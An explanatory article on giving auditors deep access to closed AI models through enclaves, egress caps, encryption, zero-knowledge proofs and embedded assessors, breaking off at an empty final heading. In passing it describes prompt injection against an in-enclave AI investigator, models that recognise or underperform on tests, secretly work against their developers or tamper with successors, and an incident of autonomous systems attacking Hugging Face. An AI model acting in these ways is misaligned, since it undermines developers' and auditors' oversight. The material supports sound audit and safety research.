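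Intervention graphs appeal to developers mainly because someone can read them before they run. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, which makes it unsafe for several users to share one copy of the model. NNsight instead builds graphs from known operations and can work out the dimensions and number format of each result in advance. A program could therefore calculate how many bytes a request would export and reject it if it exceeded a limit.

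NDIF does not offer closed models, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the design. A company would have to decide what can be saved instead of letting the researcher decide. It would also have to hide the architecture, because NNsight users first download a "meta version" of the model, which describes its parts without the weights. Trask and colleagues hope to use this kind of deferred execution to hide architectures in future audits. NDIF users work with a copy of the weights, so their changes don't affect the shared model. A company with secret weights would need to stop requests from saving any of that copy.

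Pour Demain's enclave run used a more limited tool, vllm-lens. According to *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing it, the tool works only with the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The post lists this as a downside, but in an audit it helps protect the model's weights. Nonlinear steps separate each layer's reading from the next, so the auditor doesn't see both the input and output of a weight matrix. The last layer is an exception if the auditor can also see full log-probabilities, because a single matrix connects the two. The tool also scales well, completing a full evaluation on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes.

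### A design for closed models

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes "de facto glass-box" access to closed models. The model runs in an enclave. A standardised "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor signals for analysis without revealing the raw weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" limits how much of the model anyone could extract from the results.

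Pour Demain's whitepaper describes an architecture along the same lines. McCann-Sayles and Verma list the four operations it offers. Each needs its own limit on what comes back:

| Operation | A possible use in an audit | What the interface should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing activations | Training a deception probe | Activations from users' text; both sides of any weight matrix |
| Steering | Suppressing test awareness | Activations recorded after steering |
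| Analysing expert routing | Finding which experts handle hazardous topics | The experts' labels for each token |
| Computing input gradients | Searching for prompts that defeat safeguards | The gradients themselves |

Gradients can reveal model weights. For example, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the vector that enters the last weight matrix is that token's row of the matrix.

The ICML paper also sets out a formal threat model, which specifies who might attack the system and how, and analyses the remaining risks. It describes three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently, to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. Whichever topology they choose, the parties have to decide who controls the egress check. Sole control could let a developer block an embarrassing result by calling it a leak, or let an auditor approve the release of users' data. Software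 in an enclave can apply rules that both approved beforehand, but it can't deal sensibly with cases the rules don't cover.

Only part of this system exists. The interface is still a design, and the paper recommends starting with a pilot facility. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain's technical brief demonstrates both the access-control layer and activation capture. But the demonstration used GLM-5.1, an open model, so the controls had no secret weights to protect.

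### How harmless numbers add up

Suppose the interface accepts only linear probes and returns one score for each. In a model of width 2, the probe (1, 1) returns 5 and the probe (1, −1) returns 1. The activation's two entries therefore add up to 5 and differ by 1, so the activation is (3, 2). For the example model, the auditor makes 8,192 probes the rows of a matrix *P* and collects their scores on one activation *h* in a list *s*:

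*s* = *P h*, so *h* = *P*⁻¹*s*

This works as long as no probe is a combination of the others.

An auditor could start with a genuine deception probe and make a second by adding 0.01 to its first entry. The difference between the two probes' scores is 0.01 times the first entry of the activation. Doing the same for every other entry produces 8,193 probes in total, and their scores together reveal the entire activation. All of these probes are about equally good at detecting deception, so they could all pass inspection as deception probes.

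If the probes run on activations averaged over a response, the auditor gets the averaged activation. If they run on every token, the auditor gets the activation at each token and, with the model's weights, can usually recover the prompt word for word. A cap on output size might not prevent this. At four bytes each, 8,192 scores for one conversation are 33 KB, less than the 40 KB an honest auditor needs for one score on each of the 10,000 conversations.

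An attacker might need fewer than 8,192 probes. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so 122 four-byte scores could hold a conversation of 3,900 characters. Nobody has shown how to read a conversation from so few scores, but a developer shouldn't assume that 8,000 probes are safe just because the algebra requires 8,192.

Confirming a guess takes even less information. The earlier example of a clinic's standard form had 100,000 possible combinations of patient and diagnosis. An auditor who had the weights and knew the rest of the conversation could compute the score for every combination. A six-digit score can take a million values, so a single score would often identify the right patient. If the auditor saw only which of ten equally full bands the score fell into, about 10,000 combinations would remain possible.

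Yes-or-no answers have a similar weakness if the auditor can move the cutoff. The auditor can ask whether a score between 0 and 1 is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow the score to an interval of about a thousandth. An auditor who can run arbitrary code could replace the probe with a program that outputs a user's social security number as a "deception score", since four bytes are enough to encode any nine-digit number.

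### Rules and a cap for the example audit

These attacks suggest the following rules:

- The auditor registers one probe before it runs on users' conversations, including its layer, cutoffs and method of averaging. The software checks the probe's hash and rejects any other.
- A budget limits how many probes can run on the same conversations. It has to apply to all auditors together, since two of them could each run half of the probes and pool the scores.
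- The software sorts scores into ten bands. Most of the tiny differences between nearly identical probes then disappear, though a few scores will still cross the edge of a band.
- Results cover a minimum number of conversations and always the same set. The software adds noise to each count, with a standard deviation of about 14 by the earlier calculation.
- Requests can use only approved operations. A person reviews any other code before it runs.
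- A total cap covers everything that leaves, including text.
- A log records each request, who approved it, and the size and hash of the result. The developer can search it for suspicious patterns, such as a series of nearly identical probes.

To set the cap, the parties can compare what the auditor needs with what a thief would want:

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| Ten counts, one for each band of scores | 40 bytes |
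| Individual scores for 10,000 conversations | 40 KB |
| Text of 2,000 responses, with and without steering | 6 MB |
| One value matrix, among the smallest of the main matrices | 17 MB |
| Averaged activations at four layers for 2,000 prompts | 131 MB |
| One matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns | 134 MB |
| Input-output pairs that determine that matrix | 268 MB |
| All the weights | 140 GB |

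A cap of 150 MB would leave room for the activations in the original request, but it could also let an auditor extract the matrix, even though the cap is only about a thousandth of the size of the weights. Extracting the matrix takes 268 MB only when both the inputs and the outputs have to leave. If the auditor already knows the inputs, or a program copies the matrix directly, 134 MB is enough. Eight value matrices would also fit under the cap.

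If the probe is trained on the developer's side, the 131 MB doesn't have to leave, and the cap can be 10 MB. The responses take about 6 MB, which leaves room for the training scores and several hundred thousand tokens of reasoning and further chat. The cap is 1/27 of the 268 MB, smaller than a single value matrix, and 1/14,000 of the weights. Two audits together could still extract a value matrix, so the interface also has to block requests for weights or for both sides of a matrix. Even if those checks fail, the cap makes stealing the whole model impractical.

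The 10 MB limit does much less to protect users, because a file that size could hold the text of 2,500 conversations. Users' protection comes from restricting the output to ten noisy counts, delivered once. The individual scores stay on the developer's machines, where the auditor uses them to find the flagged conversations. The auditor may still remember what those conversations said, and no rule about which data may leave covers that.

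### When each answer raises a new question

Such rules work when the parties can write the question down in advance, but interpretability research is often more open-ended. An auditor might notice that the probe reacts to medical answers, look at a later layer, find a feature linked to reassurance, and steer against it to see whether the false reassurance stops. If this takes 50 rounds and each takes a working day to approve, the investigation lasts ten weeks, far longer than the 20 business days in the example request. Even at 28 minutes a round, the pace of the 2024 trial with GPT-2, 50 rounds would take 23 hours of several people's time.

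The auditor can avoid most of this delay by exploring on its own prompts, where no user data is at risk. The developer approves a set of operations once, and the auditor combines them freely until it reaches the cap. Only the final probe then needs strict review, before it runs on users' conversations.

Auditors can avoid wasting rounds by testing their methods on mock models first, like those used to prepare an enclave audit. A dummy model with random weights is enough to find bugs. Practising on an open model such as Llama 3 also shows whether the method can detect lies at all. But a mock can't reveal what is unusual about the secret model, which is what auditors look for in an open-ended investigation.

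Software can also do much of the reviewing. It can use an intervention graph to calculate how much data would leave, confirm that the probe is the registered one, and refuse requests that read activations after steering. But a person still has to test each new probe on sample conversations.

### An AI investigator inside the enclave

An AI could also investigate inside the enclave and release only its findings. It could ask thousands of questions without anyone approving each one, because the intermediate answers would never leave the enclave. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, argues that a capable model can act as a trusted third party if its inputs and outputs are restricted and it keeps no memory afterwards. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models in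 enclaves, with evidence that several parties can check.

*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which the two sides agree on and sign a plan containing every prompt for an open language model and every piece of code. They then send encrypted data to an enclave, which runs the plan. Ordinary code controls the last step, so it can limit the output to a single bit whatever the language model does. In the demonstration, an AI company may ask only what percentage of a user's chats are about work. The enclave returns only total counts, with a minimum group size of three. That minimum is low, since someone who already knows two of the chats could deduce how the model classified the third.

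Each run can release at most one bit, but the bits add up over repeated runs. The post suggests a recurring audit that releases one bit a week, or 52 bits a year, which is enough to encode a six-letter word.

The investigator also reads text written by other people, some of which may contain instructions meant to mislead it. An attacker can test these instructions on their own copy of an open model until they work. The post's main defence is to choose at random among several models when the plan runs, so an attack has to work on all of them. Each side can also add a filter that the other cannot inspect. Such a filter is unreviewed code with access to private data, so it needs to be read-only and have a very small output.

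If the investigator flags something by mistake, the flagged party can appeal. A developer might correct a typing error in the data, or use a second question to show that an apparent reference to a public figure is the name of an internal product. The post's prediction that appeals will resolve "basically any dispute" is too optimistic. Appeals correct only false alarms, because nobody appeals when the investigator misses a problem. A developer with something to hide could also search for a second question that clears a genuine flag.

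The prototype is not ready to handle real secrets. Anyone can sign in as both sides and see the data of each, and the prototype has not been tested against a determined attacker. It also works with conversations rather than activations, so an investigator for the example audit would need additional tools like NNsight.

A single bit is too little for a good audit report, but free text is risky because a 500-word report takes up about 3 KB, enough to hold most of a conversation. The investigator could instead choose from a list. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench, each with five levels of severity, plus "something else", make 71 possible answers, which fit into seven bits. If the investigator chooses "something else", people from both sides can examine the evidence on the developer's machines.

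How convincing a clean result is depends on the investigator's skill. Even with its best tool, the agent in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. A stronger model should do better, but the prototype uses open models so that both sides can inspect them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so the investigator would often be less capable than the model it was examining. Before relying on a clean result, the parties should test the investigator on models with planted behaviours and publish how many it misses.

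## Computing on encrypted activations and proving the results

An enclave protects secrets only if its chip is secure, so both sides have to trust the chip's maker. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with mathematical guarantees. Homomorphic encryption lets one side calculate with numbers it can't read. Secure multi-party computation lets two or more sides calculate a result together while each keeps its own numbers secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a result is correct without revealing the secret data used to calculate it.

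In the example audit, homomorphic encryption could let the auditor's probe score all 10,000 conversations in about a minute, without either side seeing the other's numbers. Running the whole model under encryption takes minutes for one short prompt, but the audit doesn't need that because the developer already has the model and the conversations. The computation needed to prove that a result came from the right model fell sharply in 2026, although the fastest systems prove only which words a model produced, not what its activations were.

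### A private probe

The developer has an activation and the auditor has a probe. Each wants to keep its own numbers secret, but the auditor needs to learn the probe's score on the activation.

Suppose the model has width 2, the activation is (3, 2) and the probe is (4, −1). The score is 4 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 10. Here [3] denotes an encrypted 3. With homomorphic encryption, anyone can add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by ordinary ones, without the key.

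1. The developer creates a key, encrypts the activation and sends [3] and [2] to the auditor.
2. The auditor calculates 4 × [3] − 1 × [2] and gets [10], which it can't read.
3. The auditor adds a random number, such as 57, and sends back [67].
4. The developer decrypts this and tells the auditor that the answer is 67.
5. The auditor subtracts 57 and learns that the score is 10.

A real system needs random numbers much larger than the scores. Whoever does the arithmetic must also add noise to the encrypted result, which might otherwise reveal information about their secret numbers.

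Without the random number in step 3, the developer would see the scores and could work out the probe, because it would have 10,000 activations with their scores and a probe has only 8,192 unknown numbers. An auditor can use the same algebra to rebuild an activation from the scores of 8,192 probes.

The two sides can also swap roles. The auditor encrypts the probe and sends it once, the developer multiplies it by each activation, and the auditor decrypts the scores. This suits the example better, because users' activations never leave the developer's machines, even in encrypted form. The developer can also ensure that it returns one number per conversation, and can refuse a second probe.

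Arithmetic on encrypted activations is fast. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built open-source software that runs all of Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. In one step, it multiplied the encrypted activations of 128 tokens by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in 0.24 seconds on an H100. This is like running 4,096 probes on every token. At that rate, scoring 10,000 activations of twice the width would take about 40 seconds, even with 4,096 probes instead of one. Encrypting and sending the data would take extra time.

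The auditor still has to read the flagged conversations on the developer's systems, and the developer could learn about the probe from which ones the auditor opens. The request already includes 300 conversations chosen at random. If the auditor opens these and the 100 or so flagged ones in mixed order, the developer can't easily tell which ones were flagged. But the developer would probably notice if a hundred of them were about pregnancy, which would reveal that the probe was not really looking for lies.

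### Releasing only the counts

Both versions of the private probe give the auditor a score for every conversation, whereas the safest rule for users was to release only ten noisy counts. Counting requires comparing each score with a cutoff. Comparisons are awkward when only addition and multiplication are available, and multi-party computation handles them better.

A common method splits every secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. The developer splits the activation's 3 into 17 and −14, keeps the 17 and sends the −14 to the auditor. The auditor splits the probe's 4 into 9 and −5, sends the 9 and keeps the −5. To multiply the 3 by the 4, they need

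(17 − 14) × (9 − 5) = 17 × 9 − 17 × 5 − 14 × 9 + 14 × 5 = 12

The developer has 17 and 9, so it can calculate the first product alone. The auditor has −14 and −5, so it can calculate the last. The middle two products combine numbers from both sides, so the developer and auditor exchange masked messages until each has a share of those products. They handle the scores, comparisons, counts and added noise the same way, and combine their shares only at the end.

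| Method | What the two sides exchange | What the developer learns | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted activations | 10,000 encrypted activations; masked scores | Nothing about the probe | One score per conversation |
| Encrypted probe | One encrypted probe; 10,000 encrypted scores | Nothing about the probe | One score per conversation |
| Multi-party computation | Shares, then many rounds of masked messages | Ten noisy counts | Ten noisy counts |

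*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead of multi-party computation to communication. This overhead hardly matters for one probe, but a whole model needs far more rounds of communication. *FESC* (2026) cites an earlier system, PUMA, whose paper title gives a time of five minutes for LLaMA-7B. Some schemes save time by revealing shuffled activations, but attackers can recover prompts from them.

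Fan and colleagues point out that multi-party systems can also depend on the parties not colluding. Collusion isn't a concern if the parties are the developer and the auditor, since each is protecting its own secret from the other. But if they hired two cloud companies to do the calculation instead, those companies could combine their shares and read everything.

### Why encrypting the whole model is slow

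An audit would need to run the whole model under encryption only if the auditor wanted to hide its prompts from the developer without using an enclave. The matrix multiplications are manageable, but the steps between them, such as turning attention scores into proportions, are harder because they use exponentials, division and square roots. Fan and colleagues' encryption scheme can't calculate these operations directly, so they replaced each one with a polynomial that closely approximates it.

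A polynomial is accurate only over the range of inputs it was designed for. Language models produce a few unusually large numbers, which widen the range and require longer polynomials with more multiplications. The scheme allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the software has to refresh the encrypted numbers, which is slow and adds further errors. Fan and colleagues' system allows at most 37, while the polynomials across the model's 32 layers have a combined depth of 1,290 multiplications, compared with one for a linear probe.

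With a 128-token prompt, the encrypted model took 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier design on the same hardware. At 366 seconds per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model would need eight and a half days to read 2,000 prompts of this length, before writing any responses. The example model has nearly nine times as many weights. An enclave that makes the model a third slower is a far better way to hide test questions.

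Fan and colleagues also assume that the company running the model follows the agreed procedure. Encryption would stop a dishonest developer from reading the prompts, but not from running a different model on them.

### Checking the activations by recomputing some of them

A private probe has the same weakness, since it correctly scores whatever activations the developer supplies. A dishonest developer could supply activations from a more truthful model, or alter those from the audited model's worst conversations.

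The auditor can start by asking the developer to commit to the model's weights and to the activations from every conversation. Before the audit, the developer publishes a hash of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them but prevents the developer from switching to other weights later. The auditor waits until both commitments are in place before choosing some conversations at random, and someone reruns the model on them to check whether the activations match.

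The number of checks the auditor needs depends on how many activations the developer might have altered. If it altered 100 of the 10,000, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it altered only ten, the auditor needs about 2,600 for the same chance. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a substituted model, which would affect every conversation, and much worse at catching a few careful changes.

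Whoever runs the checks also needs the weights. If the audited company is the hospital that uses Llama 3, the auditor can download them and run the checks itself. For closed models, Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that recomputation and activation fingerprints work only if the checker has the weights, the full text and the random seed used to sample the model's output. The developer of a closed model would have to allow the checks inside an enclave, where attestation shows which model ran, or find a third party that both sides trust with the weights.

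Even an honest developer's activations will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums between many small processors, and the order of the additions depends on the software and on how many prompts the GPU is processing together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that one such difference can change which word the model chooses, and with it every later word.

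These small differences make an ordinary hash useless for comparing activations. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) instead use a compact fingerprint that stays similar when the activations are similar, and they report that it can detect modified models. Any such method needs a tolerance, and a developer could make changes small enough to fall within it. Developers can also fix the order of the additions so that every run gives identical results, often with only a small slowdown. Matching is easier in the example audit than in most because the model rereads stored conversations, so a rounding difference can't change the text.

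*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes less computation than a full proof. The developer commits to all the activations from a run, then discloses only those along a path of neurons through the model, with the weights that connect them. On Llama-2-7B, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But each check discloses about 3.4 MB of activations and weights, so a closed developer could allow only a limited number of checks and should restrict them to the auditor's own prompts.

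### Zero-knowledge audits

With zero-knowledge proofs, a developer can be audited without giving anyone else the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) proposes a two-stage audit. The developer first publishes hashes of its training data and weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it used the same data and weights. The auditor learns only the answer and the model's architecture, which the method doesn't hide.

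South and colleagues proposed a related idea in the same year, in which a developer publishes benchmark scores with proofs that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues cited both papers as possible ways to give auditors deeper access, but thought these tools probably needed to become more efficient and easier to use. Proving how a model was trained remains harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length and randomness of training, and describes the work so far as early measurements and prototypes.

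Proving what a trained model does has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a developer commits to a model and can then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

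| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One pass through the model | 388 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random parts of the calculation | 450 s | Security proof unfinished |

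The example's 10,000 conversations contain 10 million tokens, which FlashProve could process in about 25 hours at its measured speed. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, while the example model uses all 70 billion. If the time grows in proportion to the weights used, the job would take four to five days on one GPU, which is reasonable for an audit.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model, and that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to establish the protocol's security, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. The program that creates the proofs has not been checked this way. A bug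 in that program shouldn't cause a correct checker to accept a false proof, but it could leak the developer's weights.

Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words, while by default FlashProve checks only the most likely next token after each window. But Solberg warns that reopening the committed weights in proofs of Sable's type would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. An audit with a separate proof for each of 10,000 conversations would reach half that number. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open models. An auditor with suitable hardware could recompute an open model's results itself faster than they could be proved, since proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so the proof is more useful for convincing other people later.

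### From a proven reply to a proven score

The example audit needs a proof about activations at layer 40 rather than the model's reply. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that nearly provides this. The developer commits to the activations that enter and leave each layer, and proves that applying the layer's committed weights to the first set produces the second. Each layer's output commitment has to match the next layer's input commitment, so the proofs form a chain from the text to any chosen layer. In the example, the chain could stop at layer 40, and one more small proof would show that the score is the probe multiplied by the average of that layer's activations. If the probe is encrypted, this last proof would also have to cover the encrypted multiplication.

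Most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard exams, so the conversion seems to preserve the models' abilities, but none of these tests measured its effect on a deception probe. The auditor could run the probe on both versions of the example model, using its own 2,000 prompts, and compare the scores.

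Song avoids the substitute model by allowing a small rounding error in each step of the ordinary calculation and proving only a random sample of the steps. The sample has to be large because a dishonest developer could keep generating proofs until the random sample missed its cheating. With Song's default settings, the proof checks 315 samples, and a developer could still skip just under half of the calculation without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation takes 2,073 samples. If the auditor chooses the samples after the developer has committed to the run, the developer can't keep retrying, and the auditor needs far fewer samples.

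A valid proof also shows only that the result came from the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a company can hide a small model inside the weights of a large one, with some layers that pass their input through unchanged, and still produce valid proofs. For an audit, the greater danger is that the developer commits to a specially prepared model and serves customers a different one. The developer therefore also needs to prove that customers' replies came from the committed weights. Proving a reply with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, so proving every reply would be far too expensive. Proving one in 1,000 replies, chosen after the developer has sent them, would add less than 10% to the GPU time.

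For most audits, an enclave and some spot checks will be easier. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for software audits, with sampling or enclaves for large volumes and full proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others must be able to recheck without trusting any hardware.

### Leaky answers and bad tests

Tlaie and Farrell treat the privacy of inputs and the privacy of outputs as separate problems, and encryption solves only the first. An auditor who runs enough private probes can still rebuild an activation from their scores, and encryption makes this harder to notice because the developer can't see that the probes are nearly identical. The limits on probes and results must therefore still apply. Song shows that failed proofs can also leak information. If rounding sometimes prevents a system from producing a proof, and these failures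 depend on hidden activations, an outsider can learn something about those activations by asking enough questions.

The developer also chooses what goes into the calculation, so it could leave its most embarrassing conversations out of the 10,000 and every score would still be correct. To prevent this, it could commit to its complete log of conversations before the audit and then draw the sample using a public source of random numbers. This would not help if the log itself were missing conversations.

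A proof also doesn't improve the test itself, so a deception probe would miss just as many lies with a proof attached to every score. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say that designing tests that still work when a developer has trained its model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. They think special hardware could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but that doing so while keeping the training private would also be very difficult.

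## Admitting auditors to the developer's own systems

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work in the developer's offices and on its machines, under a contract that limits what they may see and publish. They could inspect the logging software and question the engineers who maintain it to assess whether the developer's log of conversations is complete, which a proof can't show. They have more freedom than an enclave or a restricted interface allows, but they also depend on the company they are examining, and much of what they learn stays secret only if they keep their promises.

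In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, one of which studies the insides of models. OpenAI's outline of what assessors may receive doesn't list customers' conversations. Less than three weeks after the announcement, another of the four complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment.

### The case for working on site

Embedding helps most when each result raises a new question. The 50-round investigation described earlier takes ten weeks if each round needs a day for approval. An embedded auditor who can run a round in an hour without approval could finish it in less than seven working days. The auditor can also ask the people who trained the model about anything strange.

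Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. A model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model in use. Models can also recognise tests. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and says the problem arose too early in development for a final test to catch it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

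Working on site also avoids sending sensitive files to the auditor, such as the 160 GB of activations from one layer in the example. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if the tests rely on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the company can't safely share. An auditor at one of the company's terminals could rerun them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by Charnock, likewise argues that embedding auditors allows deeper access under stronger security controls.

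### The risks to each side

Keeping files on the developer's own systems doesn't stop an embedded auditor from reading them. Turning activations back into text is easiest for someone who can run the model, which embedded auditors usually can and outside auditors often can't. A contract that gives embedded auditors the activations from users' conversations but withholds the text would therefore protect users very little. The developer should apply the same rules to the activations as to the text.

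Controls on devices work well against the theft of large files, such as 140 GB of weights, but they can't stop an auditor from remembering that a model has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Only vetting, confidentiality terms and limits on what each auditor sees protect facts that small.

Working on the developer's machine also exposes the auditor's methods. For example, the developer could copy a deception probe that the auditor builds there. The auditor could keep some test questions elsewhere and run them later in an enclave, but would lose the speed of working on site for that part of the audit.

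### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme followed Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors ten days later. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

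On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the first three assignments, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
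| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Some released and unreleased models, saved copies from training, training data, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved copies of the model, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
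| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, or 30 weekdays minus the Christmas and New Year holidays. That is close to the 20-business-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for their two lower levels of access.

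The Frontier Model Forum's report lists three functions of outside assessment: checking the developer's work, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying skills or staff the developer lacks. Transluce is mostly checking OpenAI's work. METR is using other methods and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire comes closest to supplying extra skills, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

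### Who sees activations or users' data

Goodfire's interpretability researchers almost certainly work with activations, since their task is to analyse model internals. The descriptions of the other three assignments don't mention activations. The omission is surprising for Apollo, whose earlier paper with AVERI included intermediate activations in the minimum access evaluators should receive. One of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is also whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its safeguards. If some of that reasoning never appears in the model's text, Apollo will need activations to find it.

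The assessments focus on models in training and models used by OpenAI's staff, so they need customers' conversations less than the example audit does. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, assessors can receive saved models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on their task. Training data could still contain users' words if the company trains on their conversations. Records of internal use could contain anything employees typed, including personal matters and the company's plans.

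Transluce lists terms on access, payment, vetting, disputes and publication, but none on how its staff must handle personal data. An audit of real conversations would need such terms.

### Terms on the site, disputes and publication

OpenAI's protocols cover a secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. A cooling-off period is a wait before someone changes jobs or takes on certain work. It can limit the know-how an assessor carries to a rival, or remove one reason to write a lenient report about a company the assessor might join. The contract needs to specify which moves the cooling-off period covers.

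The Transluce agreement shows how the other protocols can work. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power. It must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

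Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. An assessor can therefore appeal above the managers whose work it is criticising, but only within the same organisation.

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The board committee will receive the complete findings.

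Apollo's terms are similar but include a useful safeguard. Apollo says, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also describe how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

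It is less clear who makes the final decision on redactions. Both assessors say OpenAI has the right to request them, while NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. A contract should state what happens when an assessor refuses a request.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it confirms the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. Here an attestation is a statement by the company, not one signed by a chip. The rule could keep Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement that Apollo can't confirm independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

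Developers influenced publication before anyone was embedded in this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

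### Anthropic's commitments

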